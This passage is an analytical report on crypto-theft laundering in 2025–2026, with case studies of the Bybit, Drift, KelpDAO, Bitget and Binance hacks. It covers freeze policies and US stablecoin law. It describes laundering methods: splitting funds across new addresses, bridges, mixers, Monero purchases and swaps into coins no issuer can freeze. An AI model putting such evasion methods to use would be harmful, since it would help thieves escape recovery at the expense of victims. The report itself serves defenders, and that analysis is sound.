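Money moved before public disclosure in 68.1% of hacks in the first half of 2025 and in 84.6% in the second, or about 76% over the year. ForkLog's *Cybercriminals accelerate laundering of cryptoassets* describes the 68.1% figure as the share of attacks in which money moved before companies had detected the breach. It also reports that security systems recorded 84% of the incidents on the day they happened. A victim can detect a theft within minutes and spend a day calling exchanges and issuers before disclosing it, partly because an announcement would also alert the thief to the search.

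The average head start of more than 20 hours is therefore the time before the public knew. Defenders may have been working for much of it, though it is unclear how much. Long delays in disclosure, such as Ronin's six days, also raise the average.

Global Ledger reports that thieves' head start shrank from 23 hours in the first half of 2025 to 11 hours in the second, and credits faster public reporting. But its chart shows that disclosure took about a day and a half on average in both halves. At least some of the change came from the thieves, who first moved funds four hours later on average in the second half. A larger share of thieves also had a head start in the second half.

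Attacks on bridges follow a similar sequence, but more slowly. Global Ledger examined 34 that took place between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, with total losses of nearly $2.9 billion. On average, the first transfer came 2 hours 15 minutes after the attack and the public report after about 22 hours. The funds moved before disclosure in 85% of cases, and victims recovered about 1.5% of the stolen money.

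### What changed in 2026

Sypalo and Syrotin compare the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026. The average time before a theft was disclosed fell from 37.2 hours to 17.7, while the time from disclosure to the first deposit at an exchange or mixer grew from 50.8 hours to 75.5. They suggest that earlier publicity pressures thieves to wait longer or take more roundabout routes.

Together, the two intervals from theft to first deposit lasted 88 hours in early 2025 and about 93 in early 2026, so thieves slowed down by only roughly 6%. Defenders have more time after disclosure mainly because disclosure comes sooner. The extra time still helps because exchanges can use it to watch for the money.

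The comparison also skips the second half of 2025. The table fills it in from the figures in Global Ledger's full-year survey.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 119 | 136 | 224 |
| Stolen | $3.01bn | $1.03bn | $1.32bn |
| Theft to disclosure, average | 37 hours | about 36 hours | 18 hours |
| Theft to first deposit, average | 88 hours | about 160 hours | about 93 hours |
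| Share of value returned | 4.6% | about 12% | 10.9% |

Thieves reached their first exchange or mixer much sooner in 2026 than in the preceding half-year. For the first half of 2025, the earliest report gives 88 hours in a chart and 158 in the text, but only 88 fits the later figures. The averages vary too much to infer a trend from either the slowdown in 2025 or the reversal in 2026. The number of hacks also nearly doubled in a year. If the newer survey includes more small thefts, part of the change in timing reflects which hacks it covers.

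Sypalo and Syrotin report a 136% rise in the share of stolen value returned, but acknowledge that faster disclosure may not be the cause. According to the table, the rise occurred between the first and second halves of 2025, and the share then fell slightly. The first-half share was low partly because the Bybit theft made up nearly half of that period's losses. Without Bybit, the share would have been about 6.5%.

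Blockaid's estimate for 2026 is far lower. By 2 September, victims had received $9.8 million of $1.18 billion, or 0.8%, and another $81.4 million had been frozen but not returned. Including the frozen money raises the share to 7.7%, much closer to Sypalo and Syrotin's 10.9%. Sypalo and Syrotin may have counted some frozen money as returned, because their examples of successful recovery include $71 million that was still frozen, awaiting a vote. The two estimates may also cover different hacks.

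In Blockaid's data, money was frozen or recovered in only five of the 60 attacks. Protocols, governing bodies and validators protected $90.4 million of the $91.2 million frozen or returned.

### Bridges, mixers and idle money

Global Ledger also tracks where the money goes, and the full-year survey gives the amounts below. DeFi (decentralised finance) means trading and lending services that run on smart contracts. The figures for mixers include similar privacy services.

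| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Through bridges | $1.5bn | $511m |
| Into DeFi | $170m | $732m |
| Into mixers | $339m | $311m |
| Into exchanges | $453m | $77m |
| Unspent | $1.61bn | $372m |
| Frozen or destroyed | $379m | $5.8m |
| Returned | $139m | $124m |

The rows overlap because a thief can send the same dollar over a bridge, trade it in DeFi and then stop moving it. Bridges handled $2.01 billion over the year, more than three times the $650 million for mixers. Global Ledger concludes that bridges have overtaken mixers as the preferred tool.

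That result is due to one theft, from Bybit, in which the thieves sent $1.38 billion over bridges. Without that money, the total for bridges is about $630 million, slightly less than the total for mixers. Bridges still led in the second half of the year, when there was no theft on Bybit's scale, but only by 1.6 to 1.

Mixers break the trail of stolen funds, so Global Ledger stops tracing there, but funds that cross a bridge often remain visible on the other side. Some bridges publish tools for following them. The head of Allbridge, a bridge company with a commercial interest in the question, told Global Ledger that crossing chains now exposes thieves to more scrutiny than it used to.

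About half of the money stolen in 2025, $1.97 billion, was "unspent", meaning it had never moved or had stopped moving. Much of it had moved before stopping, since the money stayed where it was in only 12 of the first 119 hacks. The total combines Global Ledger's figures for the two half-years, each based on what it could see at the time. The first-half figure of $1.61 billion did not change between the two surveys, although thieves may have moved some of that money in the meantime.

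Some thieves leave stolen money untouched for months. Barrington (2026), in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, describes a thief who waited two months before starting to mix the proceeds. Such a delay helps defenders only if someone can freeze the coin. Blockaid counted $287 million from 16 attacks that was held at known addresses but could not be frozen, much of it in native coins.

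The $385 million listed as frozen needs correcting because it includes $84 million from the Iranian exchange Nobitex that the attackers destroyed as a political gesture. It also includes the $162 million from Cetus, which was later released for distribution. If all the Cetus money reached the victims, the share returned in 2025 would be about 10.5% instead of 6.5%.

That leaves about $139 million frozen by everyone else, including issuers and exchanges. Tether alone froze $1.26 billion in 2025, by BlockSec's count, so most of what Tether freezes probably comes from scams, sanctions cases and older crimes rather than hacks in the previous few months.

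### How an exchange stops a deposit

An exchange can see a deposit on the ledger before adding it to the customer's balance. Screening software compares the sending address, and the addresses that funded it, with lists of addresses linked to thefts, mixers or sanctions, and gives the deposit a risk score. If the score exceeds the exchange's limit, the exchange holds the deposit, and the customer can't trade or withdraw it until a member of staff reviews and approves it.

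This works only if the list already includes the thief's address or the software can connect the deposit to a listed address. Thieves make that harder by splitting the money and passing it through many new addresses, so each deposit looks harmless. Global Ledger adds that checking a deposit once on arrival is not enough, because analysts may label an address after its money has come in. An exchange has to keep rechecking recent deposits.

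Holding deposits also inconveniences honest customers, which limits how readily an exchange can do it. Suppose an exchange receives a million deposits a day, 100 of them stolen, and its software flags 90% of the stolen deposits and one in 1,000 of the honest ones. It would hold 90 stolen deposits and about 1,000 honest ones. Reviewers would have to quickly release the honest deposits, more than nine in ten of those held, without also releasing the stolen ones.

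If a reviewer confirms the suspicion, the exchange needs a legal basis to keep the money frozen for long. Marcin Zarakowski, who runs the recovery company Recoveris, told Global Ledger that a service may freeze funds voluntarily for a few days but that police usually need much longer. Many services also hesitate when the victim and suspect are in different countries. According to Oleksandr Plakhotnyuk of Ukraine's cyberpolice, most of the delay in urgent cases comes from verifying the request, confirming the sender's authority and deciding whether the matter is really urgent. He recommends standard forms, named contacts and agreements made in advance.

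Courts are slower still. *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin* (Lyon, 2026) describes a freezing order dated 18 November, 20 days after the Binance theft of 29 October 2026.

Exchanges can block stolen funds only if thieves send the funds to them. Of the money stolen in 2025, Global Ledger traced $530 million, or 13%, to exchanges. The amount fell almost sixfold between the first and second halves of the year, partly because thieves stole much less. Global Ledger attributes the drop to thieves avoiding exchanges that might block them. As a share of losses, deposits at exchanges fell by half, from 15% to 7.5%. Deterrence could explain that fall, although the true share is probably higher because the figures omit money that reached exchanges through mixers.

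### The 10-to-15-minute window

Global Ledger advises exchanges that they typically have 10 to 15 minutes to act after stolen money arrives at the exchange. The key findings at the front of the company's first report describe the same figure as the time available to react to "an incident", which could be misread as the time a victim has after the theft. That reading would contradict Global Ledger's finding that the first deposit takes days on average.

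Neither survey gives data for the window, and their method could hardly have produced any. Global Ledger stops tracing when money enters an exchange, and measuring the window would require the exchange's records of when it credited the deposit and when the customer withdrew it. The figure may reflect the experience of compliance staff, and it is plausible for an exchange that credits deposits promptly. An exchange can set the length of the window itself by holding a suspicious deposit until review, so the figure is not a fixed limit.

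Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026), a longer edition of the full-year survey, gives targets for each step of the response, which show more clearly how the time is spent.

| Step | To stop 98% of cases | To stop half of cases | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim reports the hack | 10 minutes | 24 hours | about 1.5 days |
| Analysts label the addresses | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 1 to 2 weeks |
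| Software alerts the exchange | 1 second | 30 seconds | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Exchange blocks the deposit | 1 second | 30 seconds | under 30 seconds |

By these averages, an exchange can receive an alert and block a deposit well within 10 minutes if the address is already labelled. But reporting takes 1.5 days and labelling at least a week, so the label arrives after eight days or more, while the average first deposit in 2025 came after 5.2 days. An exchange could therefore meet a 15-minute target every time and still let the money through because it had received no alert.

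Global Ledger does not explain how it derived the targets, and the 98% is hard to accept because thieves used mixers in 45% of the 2025 hacks, and no exchange can block a deposit into a mixer. The same table includes a column for the company's own product, which it says labels addresses within an hour. The longer edition also repeats the first survey's recommended 15-minute target for reviews and advertises a feature that lets staff decide within the 10-to-15-minute window. None of this makes the timings from the ledger wrong, since other companies can check them, but the figures most relevant to what an exchange should buy have the least evidence behind them.

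### Alert networks

An alert network is meant to shorten the labelling step by sharing a thief's addresses with many exchanges at once, before the money arrives. TRM Labs runs one called the Beacon Network. The company's *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* describes using the network to alert partners while tracing the stolen money.

The potential benefit is large if labelling really takes a week or more, but it depends on exchanges acting on the alerts. The investigator Richard Sanders told Global Ledger that some exchanges take no action even when closing the customer's account is the only reasonable response. Thieves can also choose an exchange outside the network. False alerts spread as fast as correct ones, so Sanders argues that a credible party should verify community alerts before compliance teams rely on them.

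In the Binance case, such alerts accounted for at most roughly $300 million in frozen funds. TRM puts the total frozen at about $2.7 billion, of which Tether and Circle froze about $2.4 billion within hours. The remainder includes any funds that exchanges and others froze without an alert. A proper test of the network would count the deposits that partners held because of an alert and subtract those that their own screening would have caught.

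Chainalysis, TRM's main competitor, has published much larger totals, but they measure volume rather than speed. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites the company's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 20 times what Global Ledger counts as stolen in hacks. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of it. The hack surveys therefore cover a small and unusually visible part of crypto laundering, and scam proceeds or payments for illegal goods may move quite differently.

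Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialised networks that sell laundering as a service. If stolen coins sit untouched for months, this does not necessarily mean the thief is still waiting to be paid. A hacker may have already sold them to such a network at a discount, even though they still look unspent on the ledger. A later freeze would then cost the launderer money, not the hacker.

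## Case reports: Bybit, Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget

Defenders caught a quarter of the stolen money in one theft and almost nothing in another. How much they catch depends on who can freeze the coin and whether they are willing to, which surveys of how quickly thieves usually move money don't show. The table compares four large thefts, and its last column gives the money frozen or recovered as a share of the amount stolen.

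| Theft | Amount | Kind of coin | Alarm | First freeze | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46bn | Mostly ether | About 30 minutes after the theft | Within two days | 3.8% |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285m | Various tokens, then mostly USDC | Within about two hours | None by Circle | Close to zero |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292m | A token backed by ether, then partly ether | The same weekend | Two to three days after the theft | 24% |
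| Bitget, September 2026 | $387.5m | Various coins, then mostly native coins | The same day | Within four days | 0.08% |

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Three quarters of it was ether, about 400,000 in all, and the rest was tokens that represent ether deposited to help secure the Ethereum network. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, had unknowingly helped approve the transaction that emptied the wallet. A colleague told him about the loss half an hour later, and he announced it publicly about an hour after that.

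An alarm after half an hour is fast compared with those in the surveys, but no issuer could freeze the ether. Two days after the theft, Bybit announced that its partners had frozen $42.9 million. Nearly all of that was probably a single batch of 15,000 cmETH, which the token's developers recovered. Tether froze about $181,000 of the total.

Zhou then published running tallies of where the money was. "Gone dark" means that investigators had lost the trail.

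| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share of the money that investigators could no longer trace first fell, presumably because they picked up some trails again, and then rose. On each date, they could follow at least two thirds of the money, but the frozen share grew by less than one percentage point in seven weeks. The thieves had converted most of the ether into bitcoin, largely through THORChain, whose operators declined to block the conversions.

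Bybit offered a bounty of 10% of any money recovered, split equally between whoever froze it and whoever traced it. By early March it had paid out about $2.2 million, which at 5% corresponds to roughly $44 million, so most of the reward probably went to the people who had rescued the cmETH. Of the 5,443 reports Bybit received in the first 60 days, Zhou counted only 70 (1.3%) as valid. A bounty can recruit more tracers, but someone has to sort through the invalid reports while the money is still moving.

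Bybit also had a public dispute with eXch, a swap service that did not ask its customers for identification. In the tally of 4 March, Zhou attributed most of the dark money, about 16% of the total, to eXch. eXch had refused Bybit's request to block the funds, complaining that Bybit had earlier treated deposits from eXch's customers as suspect. It denied laundering money for North Korea but acknowledged handling a small part of the proceeds. German police shut eXch down and seized cryptocurrency worth €34 million at the end of April 2025, more than two months after the theft and too late to stop the swaps. The seized money came from eXch's business as a whole, so it doesn't belong in Bybit's recovered total.

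### Bitget

The Bitget theft, 19 months later, left even less for issuers to freeze. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* that the exchange's own systems flagged unauthorised transfers on 24 September 2026. The attacker had obtained high-level internal credentials through a flaw in another company's security product and used them to send fraudulent withdrawal commands. Bitget suspended withdrawals and put the loss at $351.6 million. It later raised the figure to about $387.5 million because it had found more affected transfers in its records, not because more money had left.

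White reports in *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals* that Circle and Tether froze $318,000, about 0.08% of the amount stolen. The attacker had swapped the vast majority of the funds into coins that no issuer can freeze.

Yet most of the money then stopped moving. Whale Alert's *AMLBot says Bitget hacker routed about 4 BTC through Wasabi CoinJoin* (2026) relays Bitget's statement that about $343 million, or 89% of the loss, was untouched at the attacker's addresses three days after the theft. The 4 bitcoin that AMLBot traced into a coinjoin were worth roughly $320,000, about as much as the issuers had frozen. Faster tracing would have helped little by then, because the location of the coins was already known. The time to stop the funds was before the attacker swapped them or, better, before they left Bitget, but the fraudulent commands had bypassed the exchange's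 risk controls.

Bitget's customers were also affected. They waited four days to withdraw bitcoin, and Bitget scheduled the last services to return on 2 October. Bitget said that its Protection Fund, worth more than $464 million, would cover the loss, but such a fund can only reimburse customers fully, not recover the stolen assets.

### A $120 million USDT balance in June 2026

An issuer has a better chance of freezing money that arrives in its own coin. CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT* describes a Tron address that received 120.2 million USDT on 11 June 2026 and began sending it out by several routes. Tether reportedly froze about $72 million before it could leave. The owner and source of the money are unknown, and nobody has publicly connected it to a theft, so the case shows only how suspicious money moved. Tether has not confirmed the freeze.

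About $48 million escaped before the freeze, an escape share of 40%, which is lower than the 71.9% Bitquery found for Tron addresses frozen in their first week. More than $12 million went to deposit addresses at the exchange KuCoin, about $8 million to instant swap services and more than $8 million over a bridge to Bitcoin and Ethereum. That leaves up to $20 million for direct orders of Monero, a coin whose ledger hides the sender, recipient and amount. The swap services may also have bought some Monero.

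The money was easier to stop on some of these routes than on others. KuCoin could still lock an account, so a quick response there could have raised the total caught from $72 million to about $84 million. Money converted to Monero is much harder to pursue, because an exchange that later receives it cannot use the ledger to trace it back to the Tron address.

Buying so much Monero at once raised its price from about $330 to between $420 and $438, and anyone watching the market could see the orders. If the price rose steadily to $430 during the buying, the launderer paid an average of $380 per coin, and would have lost 13% of the money spent if the price then fell back to $330. The amount of Monero for sale therefore limits how fast a launderer can move a large sum this way, although a smaller or more patient buyer would raise the price less.

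### KelpDAO and Arbitrum's emergency power

The ether in the KelpDAO case had no issuer either, but some of it was on a network whose governing body could intervene. KelpDAO accepts ether from customers, uses it to help secure several networks and gives the customers a token called rsETH. *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026) dates the theft of about $292 million to 18 April 2026. Part of the proceeds ended up as ether on Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network.

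Only the thief had the secret key to the address. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the Security Council briefly changed the rules so that the network would accept a transfer without the key.

Arbitrum accepts some instructions from Ethereum through a contract called the inbox, which passes on each instruction with its sender's address. The council replaced the inbox's code with a version that let the council name any address as the sender. It then sent an instruction under the thief's address to transfer 30,765.67 ether to a new address, and restored the original code. The council bundled these steps so that either all or none would take effect, which also prevented anyone else from using the altered inbox.

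Such an upgrade needs signatures from nine of the council's 12 members, according to Robby Greenfield, a contributor to Arbitrum's forum. The ether went to what the news aggregator index.vn describes as an ownerless wallet, and it can leave only through another action by Arbitrum's governance. Arbitrum calls this a freeze, but it is closer to a seizure because the council took the money out of the holder's control, and it did so without a court order.

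The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the time of the transfer as 11:26pm Eastern time on 20 April. Arbitrum's post dates it 21 April, which must be a slip, since The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared one hour after the time The Defiant gives. The response therefore came between two and three days after the theft. Greenfield's "within hours" is true only if counted from some later point.

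That is slower than the 60 to 90 minutes that Elem and Talmon found for delegated councils, but those councils were mostly pausing an application, while Arbitrum's had to work out a new procedure. The council also received information from law enforcement about the thief's identity before acting. According to index.vn, Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said that the council had at first leaned towards not intervening. The plan worked because the thief left the ether on Arbitrum. The council would have had no power over it if the thief had moved it to Ethereum at any time that weekend.

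The ether was worth about $71.1 million, or 24% of the loss. It was not returned to the victims immediately, and is evidently the $71 million that Sypalo and Syrotin list as awaiting a vote. If Blockaid's 60 attacks include KelpDAO, the council's action accounts for more than three quarters of the funds frozen or returned across all 60.

Greenfield supported the rescue but objected that the power behind it has no limits. The code would let the council impersonate any address in the same way, not just a thief's. Others on the forum asked who may request such an action and what evidence the council needs. The council could already upgrade the contracts before April 2026, so the rescue did not create the power. But it showed courts, police and victims that they could ask the council to use it, and the council will find it harder to say that a later request is technically impossible. Publishing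 criteria in advance would constrain the council and save some of the time it spent in this case deciding whether to act at all.

### Drift and Circle's bridge

Most of the money stolen from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, passed through a coin that its issuer, Circle, could have frozen but didn't. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) describes how hackers linked to North Korea posed as a trading firm from late 2025 and gradually won the staff's trust. On 1 April 2026 they used the access this gave them to register a nearly worthless token as collateral and raise Drift's withdrawal limits, then withdrew about $285 million in other assets.

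Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research company, dates the start of the attack to 16:05 UTC. According to an analysis quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attackers emptied the main vaults in 10 seconds, from 16:06:09 to 16:06:19. TRM Labs counts 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes, presumably including smaller ones that followed. No person could have reacted in time to prevent a 10-second theft, so the dispute is about what was done in the hours afterwards.

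The attackers swapped the many kinds of token they had stolen into USDC, then moved it from Solana to Ethereum over Circle's own bridge, the Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol. The bridge destroys USDC on one blockchain and, once Circle's system has confirmed this, creates the same amount on the other. The money therefore stayed in USDC throughout, and Circle could have frozen it on either blockchain.

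ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, said more than $230 million crossed the bridge, which is about 80% of the theft. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* quotes his complaint that Circle had six hours to freeze it. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* adds that the attackers used more than 100 transactions, which works out to roughly $2 million each. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, wrote of only "tens of millions", but it also quotes Specter, a security researcher who found that the attackers held USDC for one to three hours before converting it. That delay matters more than the speed of the bridge, because Circle could still freeze the USDC until the attackers converted it.

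Circle had an early but uncertain warning. Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an account from a site that chronicles hacks, reports that the chief executive of Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, publicly urged someone at Circle to get in touch "asap". Minutes later the executive said publicly that Drift might be under attack, but admitted not being fully certain. Drift posted its own warning at about 18:10 UTC, two hours into the attack and shortly after 2pm in New York.

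If the attackers had converted the $230 million at a steady pace over the six hours, they would have moved about $640,000 a minute. A freeze two hours in, around the time of Drift's warning, would then have caught $153 million, and a freeze an hour later $115 million. The real pace was surely uneven. The attackers would have hurried to convert the rest after noticing the first frozen address, so these figures are upper limits unless Circle had frozen all the addresses at once.

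Circle froze nothing during those hours. Later freezes by issuers or exchanges caught less than $1 million across all the attacks that Blockaid studied, so if Drift is among those attacks, later freezes cannot have changed the result much.

Tether put up $127.5 million in loans and grants to help Drift reopen. This does not count as a recovery because none of the money came from the thieves. Tether gained a customer in return, as Drift announced that it would switch from USDC to USDT when it relaunched.

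### The dispute over early freezes

Circle answered its critics on 10 April. In Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), an executive wrote that the company freezes USDC "only when we are legally compelled by an appropriate authority". Bankless' *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told an audience in Seoul that leaving such decisions to companies would create a "moral quandary". Allaire accepted directions from law enforcement as well as court orders as grounds for a freeze, so the policy was somewhat broader than the court-orders-only rule some reports describe.

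The argument for this policy is that a company freezing money on its own judgment can be wrong or give in to political pressure. Under the policy, a USDC holder can at least find out which authority ordered a freeze and challenge it with that authority. Gizmodo quotes the cryptocurrency lawyer Gabriel Shapiro as saying he would have given Circle the same advice. Omid Malekan of Columbia Business School also defended Circle and warned against letting issuers freeze funds arbitrarily.

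Critics found Circle's caution selective. Days before the Drift attack, it had frozen 16 USDC wallets in connection with a sealed civil case in the United States, and CryptoSlate describes the accounts as legitimate. Circle was arguably consistent, since it acted only when a court was involved. But if CryptoSlate is right about the accounts, that rule stopped honest businesses from using their money while letting the Drift attackers use stolen funds, which weakens the claim that waiting for legal process protects the innocent.

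Circle's terms for USDC also allow it to block addresses that it decides are connected with illegal activity, so its refusal was a choice. Circle's post acknowledges that the tools for faster intervention exist, and the company used them within hours of the Binance hack that October.

It was reasonable for Circle to wait in the first minutes, when the only public warning was a guess. Waiting became harder to justify after Drift posted its own notice. By then anyone could follow the money on the ledger, and about four of the six hours remained. A temporary hold might have saved more than $100 million, and the risk of harming an innocent holder was small by comparison. But Circle would have had no legal protection if it had judged wrongly.

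The *Drift Protocol Hack Lawsuit Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a US federal court on 14 April, seeks to hold Circle liable to a proposed class of more than 100 people for not freezing the stolen funds. An issuer can therefore expect legal trouble whether it freezes too much or too little, though it is unclear whether a court will recognise a duty to freeze without an order.

Before October 2026 Tether acted more readily than Circle, but less predictably. Weeks and Kharif report that Tether sometimes let suspect tokens go and at other times held them indefinitely. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether had charged a fee for returning frozen money. The companies' positions were sometimes closer than the Drift dispute suggests, and in 2022 they were reversed. When the Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash that year, Circle froze USDC at the listed addresses, while Tether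 waited for an instruction from law enforcement.

### The GENIUS Act

US law does not settle the dispute. The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, lets a company issue dollar stablecoins in the United States only if it can and does comply with any "lawful order". The act defines such an order as a final and valid requirement under federal law to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer of" the issuer's coins. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. US exchanges may offer coins from foreign issuers such as Tether only if those issuers are also able and willing to obey lawful orders.

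This supports Circle's claim that the law expects it to act on orders, but not the stronger claim, which critics sometimes attribute to Circle, that an issuer must wait for one. The definition also allows orders to be issued quickly, because a federal agency with the necessary powers can issue one without a judge. But someone has to identify the coins or accounts. The Drift attackers spread their USDC over several wallets and held it for only a few hours, so an order listing the addresses could have been out of date by the time Circle received it.

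Another clause treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. They must have the technical means and procedures to "block, freeze, and reject specific or impermissible transactions" that violate federal or state law. This could require more initiative from an issuer than the clause on lawful orders does. The statute doesn't specify how far the duty extends when people transfer the coin without dealing with the issuer, as they do in nearly every transfer in a theft, so its reach depends largely on the rules that regulators write.

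Congress gave the regulators until 18 July 2026 to issue those rules. The act takes effect 120 days after the final rules or on 18 January 2027, whichever comes first. The Treasury was still working on the rules, including those on financial integrity, when Circle published its post in April 2026. The act's duties were therefore not yet in force during the Drift theft, so an issuer that took no action did not breach them.

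Circle wants Congress to add a safe harbour that would protect issuers and exchanges from liability when they act early against suspected crime. It says the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on cryptocurrency markets, are opportunities to set the standards. In July 2025, before the Drift theft, a White House working group had already recommended that Congress consider a "hold law" for digital assets, which would protect institutions that voluntarily hold suspicious funds for a short time while they investigate.

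A hold limited to three days, for example, would have covered the six hours in the Drift case and given the police time to seek an order. If no order came, the issuer would have to release the money. This would be an improvement for someone whose money Tether had frozen by mistake, since the median wait among the Ethereum addresses it released was more than a year. A mistaken hold may still seriously harm the holder, such as a business that cannot pay its staff for three days. A law could require compensation in such cases, but issuers would then have less reason to freeze funds.

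A safe harbour also wouldn't force anyone to use it. Circle could accept the protection and still wait for orders, leaving the Drift plaintiffs with the same complaint. Allaire's objection was partly moral, and immunity from lawsuits wouldn't resolve that part. But it would remove the financial reason for waiting, making it easier to tell how much the moral reason had mattered.

### Comparing the cases

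In the KelpDAO and Drift cases, the decisions of a few people mattered more than the kind of coin. A native coin can sometimes be taken from a thief's own address, as when the council in the KelpDAO case took ether that had been there for up to three days. Drift shows that a coin with an issuer can be hard to stop, even when the thief spends hours using the issuer's own bridge.

The cases are much less useful for estimating how much defenders usually catch. The four thefts total about $2.42 billion, of which defenders caught roughly $127 million, or 5.3%. Without KelpDAO, that share drops to 2.6%. If the council had followed its first inclination and stayed out, defenders would have caught a much smaller share of the four thefts, even though the technology would have been the same.

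The four cases are also unusual. All were large enough to make the news, and officials or the victims suspected North Korean groups in at least three. Such groups are probably more skilled than most thieves, which would make freezing harder, but thefts this large also attract more help from tracers, exchanges and police, which would make it easier. Four cases are too few to show which effect is stronger.

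Thieves choose which coins they hold, which casts doubt even on the comparison between Drift and Bitget, where the coin seems to explain the outcome. The Drift attackers chose to convert into USDC, and Circle was publicly known to be reluctant to freeze funds without an order. If Circle had been known for quick freezes, the attackers might have converted straight into ether and accepted a worse price. The $230 million that crossed the bridge is therefore not the amount that a different policy would have saved. Estimating that amount would require comparing what thieves did before and after an issuer changed its policy.

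## Case report: the Binance hack of October 2026

In October 2026, Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in a hack, more than four times what Bybit lost. On 29 October, Circle froze $823 million in stolen USDC within an hour of the first theft, three minutes after Tether started freezing USDT. Nearly seven months earlier, Circle had let the Drift attackers move their USDC. Issuers and others froze about 44% of the funds stolen from Binance. US authorities blame North Korea, which denies involvement.

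### How the thieves got in

*Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises the security report that Binance published on 3 November. On 20 October, the attackers used an employee's compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two engineers who worked on its wallet systems, presumably meaning their computers or accounts. They then obtained a permission token for deploying software and used it on 29 October to break into the system that signs withdrawals.

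Binance's report says the investigation does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft autonomously. This does not rule out that possibility, but nothing in the events described requires it. An intruder can exploit an internal tool's existing access without a model acting autonomously.

Binance's own systems signed the thieves' transactions, so the thieves did not need its secret keys. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), they had prepared on public blockchains for about 37 hours. They funded an address through Tornado Cash and rehearsed with a few dollars of their own, the last time about four hours before the attack. Anyone could have seen these small transfers, but before the theft it would have been hard to tell that they were aimed at Binance.

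### From the first theft to the first freeze

The table lists the main events in UTC. The entries for the thefts come from Donnelly. Those for the warning and the public statements come from Chowdhary, who draws on a Straits Times reconstruction. The freeze times come from TRM Labs' count, as reported in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

| Time | Minutes since first theft | Event |
|---|---|---|
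| 20:05 | 0 | Binance's wallets start paying the thieves |
| 20:24 | 19 | One transaction takes $2.53bn from Binance's largest Ethereum wallet |
| 20:38 | 33 | Taylor Monahan, of the security collective SEAL, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | 56 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT |
| 21:04 | 59 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | 70 | Binance says it is investigating a potential security issue |
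| 21:18 | 73 | Circle's chief executive announces its freeze |
| 21:25 | 80 | Tether's chief executive announces freezes of more than $1.5bn |
| 22:01 | 116 | Ripple freezes $40.5m of its stablecoin, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | 125 | World Liberty Financial freezes $27.8m of its stablecoin, USD1 |
| 00:08 | 243 | Arbitrum's Security Council takes back about $30m |

Tether responded 56 minutes after the first theft, 37 minutes after the largest transaction and 23 minutes after Monahan's warning. TRM uses the 37-minute figure. The 23-minute figure is slightly faster than the half-hour that Elem and Talmon found typical of small groups of key holders.

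Weeks and Kharif write that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion "in 30 minutes", but they don't make clear when the 30 minutes began. If they began with the warning, Tether had finished by 21:08. The 30 minutes could also be the time Tether spent freezing, since 24 minutes passed between the first freeze and the announcement. Both readings fit TRM's times and leave out the 33 minutes before Monahan contacted Tether.

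Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that money began leaving Binance at about 20:20 and that freezes had begun by 21:14. The 20:20 time is when the thieves moved against the large Ethereum wallet, so it omits earlier payments on other blockchains. The paper gives the 21:14 time after describing stablecoins that the thieves had just sent to new addresses, and may be referring to the freezing of those coins.

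Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion before Binance said anything in public. The first freeze came 56 minutes after the theft, but a survey that measures the thieves' head start from theft to disclosure would put it at 70 minutes. Weeks and Kharif say that requests from Binance and the US government prompted the freezes. If they are right, Binance had noticed the theft before the first freeze.

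Binance was slower to shut the thieves out. Its systems kept sending money to the compromised Ethereum wallet, and *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) lists six more sweeps of that wallet between 20:41 and 23:56. At 21:29 Binance posted that customers' funds were safe, and 15 minutes later the thieves swept the wallet again. The $823 million in USDC also left after the transaction at 20:24. If Binance had cut off the thieves' access immediately, that money would have stayed in its accounts, and Circle would have had less to freeze.

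### How much was stolen and how much was frozen

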